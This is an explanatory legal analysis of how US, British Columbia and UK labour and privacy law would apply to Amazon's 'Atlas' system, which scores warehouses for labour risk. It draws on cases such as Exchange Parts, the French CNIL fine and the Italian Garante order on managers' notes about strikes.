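Suppose a warehouse's score falls to 210 and Amazon sends in its rapid response team, although managers know of no union campaign. The visit itself is lawful in all three countries. Head offices routinely send specialists to struggling warehouses, and the team may spend the week on ordinary work such as replacing scanners.

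The British Columbia board would examine the team's conduct as a whole, as it did at YVR2. According to Phan Nay, vice-chair Gurleen Sahota accepted that some of Amazon's conduct might have been defensible under the Code, but judged it in the context of a union drive and "a vulnerable workplace". Sahota concluded that anti-union animus had motivated the company.

In a similar case, the reason for the low score could help either side. A message showing that Amazon sent the team because the score had fallen after workers began signing cards would support the union's account of the motive. The same kind of record would support Amazon if the score had fallen because of injuries and heat, and the team arrived with a safety engineer. The team's actions would also matter. Press notes that the board found the "wellness checks" at YVR2 were intended to tell absent employees about the organising drive.

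The British Columbia board's guide says the restrictions on employers apply "during an organizing drive or otherwise", so a union there would not have to wait for a formal campaign to invoke them.

In the United States, motive matters less under section 8(a)(1) because the usual test is whether the employer's conduct would reasonably tend to interfere with employees' rights. The team could give its opinion of unions but could not question workers coercively or suggest that a union would be pointless. At JFK8, the judge found that Moss had done both, and that another consultant, David Acosta, had told employees that strikes would be inevitable if the union succeeded. Amazon's reason for sending them would not have excused any of this.

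Motive would matter more under American law if the team punished someone. A worker who was sent home early or supervised more closely would normally need evidence that union activity had contributed to the decision. A labour score would be weak evidence on its own because it doesn't identify the worker, but a manager's note explaining the score might be stronger evidence.

British law would give the team the most freedom. Outside a ballot, it could hold meetings and argue against recognition as long as it did not penalise union members or make forbidden offers. Once the Central Arbitration Committee had ordered a ballot, pressing workers to say how they would vote would become an unfair practice. Holding several long briefings might also support a claim of undue influence, although repeatedly opposing the union would not be enough by itself.

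### Fixing a complaint because the score fell

In this case, workers complain that a break room has two microwaves for 300 people. The labour score falls, and Amazon buys ten more microwaves. It seems strange that this could be illegal, since the workers benefit.

The US Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Exchange Parts* (1964) that an employer may not give employees benefits in order to influence a union election. The company had improved holiday and overtime benefits shortly before a vote. The court described well-timed generosity as a "fist inside the velvet glove", because employees would understand that an employer able to give benefits could also take them away.

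Amazon can lawfully buy microwaves for a warehouse where there is no union drive. The legal risk begins when it knows of a drive or suspects one, and a warehouse's tier could be evidence that it suspected one. Amazon expects Tier 2 warehouses to move into Tier 1 eventually, so a union might argue that a Tier 2 rating showed that the company suspected organising there. Amazon could reply that the rating was a forecast about conditions and didn't show managers that anybody was organising. No known decision settles which view the NLRB would take.

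The microwaves are a small benefit, and the board would consider whether Amazon would have bought them anyway. An order placed before the union drive would help Amazon's case, as would a policy of providing one microwave for every 30 workers at every warehouse, whatever its score. A message saying "buy these before the cards go round" would hurt it. Urgent safety repairs are easier to defend than extra breaks or a pay rise because the employer has a duty to make them regardless of its view of unions.

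British Columbia bans employers from using better conditions to keep workers out of a union, even when no vote is near. Whether an employer has broken the ban depends on its purpose. In *Vancouver Fire & Alarm Services* (2023), a union objected to pay rises during its application for certification. AHBL's *Labour Employment Q2 2025* (2025), a review of recent cases by a Vancouver law firm, reports that the board dismissed the complaint because the employer had planned the rises beforehand, which made them "business as usual".

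The board reached the opposite result at the EXchange Hotel in Vancouver in January 2026. According to *Labour board finds employer offered better pay, flexibility to fight unionization*, an article in the HR magazine HCAMag, the hotel's HR director kept meeting notes that recorded commitments, including raises, that managers made during a housekeepers' union drive. The board found several unfair labour practices and certified the union as a remedy. Together, the two cases suggest that Amazon would be safest if it could show that it decided on the improvement before the score fell.

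Once a union has applied for certification, section 32 of British Columbia's Code adds a stricter rule. The employer may not change pay or any other term of employment without the board's written permission. That rule would cover longer breaks, but probably not microwaves. Cancelling an improvement can be just as risky. The BC Labour Relations Board's guide includes, as an example of coercion, an employer that blamed a union drive for its failure to raise wages, when it had planned the raise before the drive began and could lawfully have paid it.

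In Britain, new microwaves for everyone would almost certainly be lawful, even if Amazon bought them to make the GMB union less attractive. The company would face legal trouble if it offered a worker a benefit for leaving the union, or promised everyone a bonus on condition that the GMB lost a recognition ballot.

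## Does Atlas break privacy law?

The labour score probably breaks no privacy law, because it describes a building rather than individual workers. Amazon faces more legal risk when it collects and analyses what individual workers write, before it produces the score. The risk is greatest in the United Kingdom, where employers must tell workers how they use such comments and must take special care with information about union membership. British Columbia and California have some comparable rules, while most other American states have very few privacy protections for employees.

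### Is a site score personal data?

Privacy laws generally cover personal data, which means information about an identifiable person. (North American laws call it "personal information".) The information doesn't have to include a name. If Amazon replaces names with employee numbers but can still look the numbers up, the data remain personal. Totals that reveal nothing about any one person are anonymous, so privacy laws don't cover them.

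| What Amazon might hold | Is it personal data in the UK? |
|---|---|
| A message-board post with its author's name | Yes |
| The same post with an employee number instead | Yes, if Amazon can match the number to a person |
| The same post with neither | Only if the wording, shift or department gives the author away |
| The average survey answer of a small team | Usually not, but it can be |
| The number of complaints about breaks in a warehouse of 2,000 people | No |
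| The warehouse's labour score | Almost certainly not |

Averages for small teams can reveal individual answers. Suppose four workers answer a survey question on a scale of 1 to 5, and their average is 4. A fifth worker joins, and the next average is 3.4. The team's total has risen from 16 to 17, so if the others answered as before, the newcomer chose 1. Amazon's rule that managers see survey results only for teams of at least four would not prevent this. Unanimous results also reveal what individuals did, since a manager who reads that all 12 people on a dock walked out knows that each of them did.

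The labour score is an inference about a site, so a high chance of a union drive at Coventry doesn't reveal whether any particular worker there supports the GMB. If Amazon used the same comments to guess which workers had joined the union, each guess would be personal data, even if it was wrong.

The law also covers the steps that lead to the final result. In the UK, collecting, storing, sorting and combining personal data all count as "processing", and so does removing the names. A company that analyses 10,000 named comments to produce one anonymous number has still processed 10,000 pieces of personal data.

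Amazon's statement that it tracks no personal data could therefore be true of the score but not of the comments used to produce it. The statement would be easiest to defend if a separate team removed all identifying details before the comments reached Atlas. Deleting names may not be enough, because a comment like "my wrist has been bad since my operation in March" could identify its author to anyone on the shift.

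### United Kingdom

The UK GDPR is the British version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the country kept when it left the EU. It requires an employer to have one of six lawful bases before processing anyone's data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, explains how these apply to employers in *Data protection and monitoring workers*. Consent rarely works, because workers may feel unable to refuse their employer. Amazon would more likely rely on "legitimate interests", which has a three-part test.

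Amazon should pass the first part, since keeping deliveries running is a legitimate aim. The second part is necessity, and Amazon would have to explain why it couldn't get much the same warning from injury and turnover figures, without reading comments. The third part weighs the company's interest against the workers' rights. The ICO warns that legitimate interests may be the wrong basis if workers would not reasonably expect the monitoring, or if some would probably object once they understood it. Hylton, the Coventry worker, didn't know about Atlas and objected when he found out. His reaction alone doesn't settle the matter, and the guidance is not law, but the third part looks like the hardest for Amazon to pass.

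Employers must tell workers what they collect and why. The guidance allows covert monitoring, meaning monitoring designed to keep workers unaware, only in exceptional cases such as suspected crime. Amazon may not have hidden Atlas in this sense, but only failed to draw attention to it. It would largely meet its duty to inform workers if its staff privacy notice said that it analyses feedback to anticipate labour disputes, even if few people read the notice. Saying only that the analysis helps improve the experience of work would not be enough. Press accounts of Atlas have not described the notice that Amazon gave its British staff.

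An employer that collects data for one purpose can't freely use it for another. In one of the ICO's examples, a company records network connections to see whether its office has enough desks. It can't then use those records to judge performance without a new justification. If Amazon told workers that their answers to its daily survey would help it improve the warehouse, using those answers to predict union drives looks like a different purpose.

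Amazon's best reply may be that Atlas only produces statistics. Reed Smith's *UK enacts Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that the Act presumes some re-uses of data, including archiving and research, to be compatible with the original purpose. Statistics get similar treatment if the results are anonymous totals and the company doesn't use the data or the results to make decisions about the individuals concerned. A labour score fits that description well, but the "deep dive" into the workers behind a discussion fits it badly, especially if managers then decide whom to approach. Amazon would also need safeguards and would generally still have to tell workers about the new use.

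The UK GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes trade union membership, health and religion. To process it, an employer must meet one of ten further conditions. The ICO's *What is special category data?* treats a guess, however uncertain, as special category data if the company intends to infer such information about a person or to treat the person differently because of the guess.

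A post that reads "I joined the GMB last week" reveals membership directly, while a complaint about breaks does not. Amazon could argue that Atlas makes inferences only about sites, so the rule on inferences never applies. But the regulator expects care even from employers who pick up union information by accident. Its guidance gives the example of a bank that checks all staff email for fraud. The bank should identify a special category condition, because some messages will be to union representatives. If Amazon's software searches the message board for talk of unions, Amazon is picking up posts about membership deliberately.

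None of the ten conditions easily fits this. Explicit consent has the same weakness as ordinary consent. The employment condition covers duties and rights under employment law, and no law requires a company to predict union drives. Another condition covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. That might apply to a Reddit post under someone's real name, but not to posts on an internal message board.

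The protection covers union membership, which is different from supporting a union or joining a strike. British workers can take part in an official strike without belonging to the union that called it. A record of who walked out would still be personal data, but it might not always count as special category data.

**Impact assessment.** An employer must assess the risks in writing before processing data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* requires an assessment for monitoring emails, instant messages and workplace chat. Amazon's message board is not quite any of these, but analysing it for signs of union activity would probably need an assessment anyway. The employer should also ask workers or their union for their views, or record a good reason for not doing so.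 Consulting the GMB might be awkward for Amazon because the system is meant to anticipate the union's campaigns. Companies don't have to publish these assessments, and none for Atlas has come to light.

#### What the 2025 Act changed

All the data protection provisions of the 2025 Act were in force by June 2026, according to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025). They took effect too late to cover the 2024 scores, but would apply to any that Amazon produces now.

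The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, for which a company doesn't have to weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses. The government's summary of the Act mentions crime prevention, safeguarding and emergencies. Forecasting strikes or union drives is not on the list, so Amazon would still have to do that weighing.

The Act also relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Clyde & Co's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) explains that these rules cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that companies may now automate more of those decisions if they provide safeguards. Atlas rates buildings and managers decide what to do, so the rules probably don't apply. They would apply if software used a building's score and a worker's record to cut that worker's shifts without a manager's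 involvement.

Atlas compares warehouses in three countries, so some British data have presumably gone abroad. If only the finished scores leave the UK, privacy law hardly restricts the transfer. If the comments leave too, Amazon must ensure that their protection abroad is not materially lower than in the UK.

### Canada

British Columbia's Personal Information Protection Act covers most private employers in the province, including Amazon. It normally requires consent, but employers may collect and use "employee personal information" without consent if doing so is reasonable for starting, managing or ending the employment relationship. They must usually tell workers beforehand what they are collecting and why.

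Whether the exception covers Atlas depends on what "managing" an employment relationship includes. Reading a complaint to fix the problem clearly qualifies. Forecasting a union drive from it is more doubtful, because the exception requires the employer to use the information solely for purposes reasonably required for that relationship. Amazon could argue that anticipating a stoppage is part of managing a workforce, and Unifor could reply that a worker's choice of union is not the employer's concern.

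Without the exception, Amazon would need consent. A worker who posts on the message board may be taken to consent to uses that would be obvious to a reasonable person, but forecasting union activity is not an obvious use. Even with consent, the Act limits a company to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Act has no special category for union membership, but the privacy commissioner could consider how sensitive this information is when deciding what is reasonable.

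British Columbia allows companies to collect "publicly available" information without consent, but only from certain kinds of source, such as directories and newspapers, so Reddit posts may not qualify. In 2021 the province's privacy commissioner and three other Canadian regulators found that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, could not rely on this exception to copy photographs from social media. The province's Supreme Court upheld the commissioner's order in 2024. But Clearview was identifying people by their faces, whereas a complaint posted under a pseudonym may not be personal information if Amazon can't tell who wrote it.

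Workers elsewhere in Canada may have less protection. Ontario has no general privacy law for employees of private companies. It requires employers with at least 25 staff to have a written policy describing how and why they monitor employees electronically, but this requirement doesn't limit what they collect.

The new union contract at YVR2 may give Unifor another way to challenge the use of workers' posts. Canadian labour arbitrators have often judged employers' surveillance by whether it was reasonable, so Unifor could try filing a grievance without first going to the privacy commissioner.

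### United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law for employees. The Stored Communications Act forbids unauthorised access to some private online material, so it could apply if a company got into a closed forum, but reading a public Reddit thread involves no unauthorised access. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), an airline executive used other pilots' names to read a pilot's password-protected website, which criticised the company and the pilots' union. A federal appeals court let the pilot's claim under the Act continue.

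State law adds little protection in most places. New York employers must give new staff written notice if they monitor phone calls, email or internet use, which could be relevant at the Staten Island warehouses. But the notice can be general, and the law doesn't stop the monitoring.

California is the main exception. The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees since January 2023, and at least two Amazon warehouses there, KSBD in San Bernardino and DJT6 in Riverside, were in the company's top two risk tiers. The company must tell workers what data it collects and why. Workers can ask to see their data, including inferences the company has used to profile them. The Act treats union membership as sensitive information, and it limits new uses of data to those compatible with the context in which the company collected it.

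Two exclusions would help Amazon. The Act doesn't cover group information that nobody can reasonably link to a person, such as the labour score. It also doesn't cover information that people have lawfully made available to the general public, which probably includes the Reddit posts. Amazon would still have to account for the survey answers and internal posts.

From 1 January 2027, California's new rules on automated decisions will cover employers that use software for significant decisions about a person, including hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and the allocation of work. These employers must give notice, a way to opt out in some cases, and an explanation on request. But the rules apply only where the software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A manager who reads a labour score and sends extra staff to Riverside is still making the decision, and that decision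 is about the warehouse rather than any one person.

A separate requirement for risk assessments may matter more. It covers certain uses of sensitive information, as well as software that infers things like an employee's behaviour or predispositions from systematic observation. Companies have until the end of 2027 to finish assessments for processing already under way before 2026. If Atlas handles union information about identifiable Californians, Amazon may have to write an assessment, and the state's privacy agency could demand to see it.

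### The French fine

In January 2024 the French regulator, the CNIL, announced a €32 million fine against Amazon France Logistique over a system other than Atlas. The case concerned warehouse workers' handheld scanners and three measures that Amazon derived from them.

The first indicator, called "stow machine gun", recorded when a worker scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while putting goods on shelves. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon reasoned that nobody can do the job properly that fast, so a very short gap suggests a mistake or a safety risk. The second recorded when a scanner had been idle for more than ten minutes, and the third covered inactivity just before and after breaks. The CNIL considered all three too intrusive.

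France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, disagreed on 23 December 2025. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of European rulings, it held that the measures served Amazon's legitimate interests and did not intrude excessively on workers' rights. It reduced the fine to €15 million, but still held that Amazon had kept the data too long. Amazon stored every indicator for 31 days and used the data for purposes including planning and performance reviews. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that the company could not show why it needed each indicator for the full period.

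Atlas scores warehouses, while the French scanners measured named individuals, and that difference helps Amazon. But Amazon's critics can point out that the scanners recorded only movements and pauses, so the French court did not have to consider opinions or union activity. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, though the UK GDPR is based on the same EU regulation.

The part about storage is probably the most useful to workers. Amazon could safely keep old scores for its monthly comparisons. If it also kept the named comments behind them, it would have to explain why the scores are not enough.

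### The Italian order

The Italian case is closer to the accusation against Atlas because it involved written notes about strikes and unions. Inspectors spent four days in February 2026 at Amazon's warehouse of about 1,822 employees in Passo Corese, near Rome. Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, published their findings in an order, *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026).

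Amazon used a platform there that prompted managers to speak to a worker, for example after an absence. One trigger was the Bradford Factor, a common formula that multiplies the days missed by the square of the number of separate absences. Ten separate one-day absences give a score of 1,000, while one ten-day absence gives 10. After the conversation, the manager could type notes into the worker's file.

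Some notes dealt with illnesses and family troubles, and others recorded who had gone on strike and why. One manager described a worker as heavily involved in a union and added, in the regulator's translation, "His/her behaviour needs to be monitored." Another noted that a worker's strike absences had stopped after their last talk about it. Amazon's policy was to keep the notes throughout a worker's employment and for up to ten years afterwards. Operations managers could see the files of everyone at the site.

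The Garante ordered Amazon to stop using these notes immediately. It gave the company seven days to check for similar notes at every Italian site that used the platform and report the results. It also banned Amazon from using four cameras near bathrooms and break areas. The order imposed no fine, and the investigation was to continue. Reuters' *Italy watchdog bans Amazon logistics unit from using staff personal data* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying it was examining the measure "with the utmost attention".

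These were files on individuals, and nothing comparable has emerged from Atlas. The regulator also relied on a 1970 Italian rule that forbids employers to investigate matters irrelevant to a worker's professional ability, and Britain has no such rule. Even so, the order makes it harder to accept Amazon's denial in October 2026 that it tracks individuals' opinions or union membership, because managers at Passo Corese had been recording that kind of information earlier the same year. Amazon may have stopped by October, or may regard the notes as lapses by particular managers, but the platform let managers store them for a long time.

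Amazon had written an impact assessment for the Italian platform in October 2022, but the assessment didn't keep notes about strikes out of workers' files.

Italian unions have since sought protection through agreements with Amazon. On 5 December 2026, three of them announced drafts that include a ban on profiling workers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Amazon Italia Logistics* (2026). The drafts cover about 14,000 people, il Giornale's *Da Amazon premi fino a 1.200 euro. E accordo sull'IA* (2026) reports, and follow a July agreement that stopped Amazon from using security footage to discipline staff. European law defines profiling as using software to evaluate a person, so the ban might not cover a system that rates only buildings, even if Amazon used one in Italy.

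### How workers could find out more

A British worker can make a subject access request, which requires an employer to hand over the personal data it holds about them, usually within a month. The request could produce the worker's own posts, any survey answers Amazon can still link to them, and any record of an employee relations event that mentions them, but it wouldn't produce the Coventry warehouse's labour score.

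The worker is also entitled to know why Amazon uses the data and who receives it. If Hylton asked whether his message-board posts had gone into Atlas, Amazon's answer would either contradict its claim about personal data or commit it to a denial that a regulator could check. Since the 2025 Act, Amazon only has to make a "reasonable and proportionate" search, so a precise question is more likely to succeed than a request for everything. The Act also requires companies to handle complaints about their use of data.

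Workers in British Columbia and California have similar rights of access. A worker at YVR2 could ask Amazon how it has used their information and who it has disclosed it to. If several workers at one site sent the same request, they could compare the answers and see whether Amazon treated their posts alike.

In March 2022, Amazon workers in Germany, the UK, Italy, Poland and Slovakia filed data access requests together, with help from the union federation UNI Global and the privacy group noyb (noyb, *Amazon Workers demand Data-Transparency*, 2022). In May 2024, unions asked European regulators to investigate the company's monitoring. Amazon told Euronews (2024) that it believed its policies complied with national and EU law. Both efforts concerned Amazon's monitoring in general and came before Atlas was public.

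A regulator can find out much more than a worker can. The ICO can require a company to produce documents and can inspect its systems, so it could establish whether names enter Atlas and how long Amazon keeps the comments. British Columbia's privacy commissioner can also investigate without waiting for a complaint. By early December 2026 nobody had reported an access request, a privacy complaint or an official inquiry about Atlas in any of the three countries. The Italian regulator opened its case on its own initiative after reading about Amazon's warehouses in the press.
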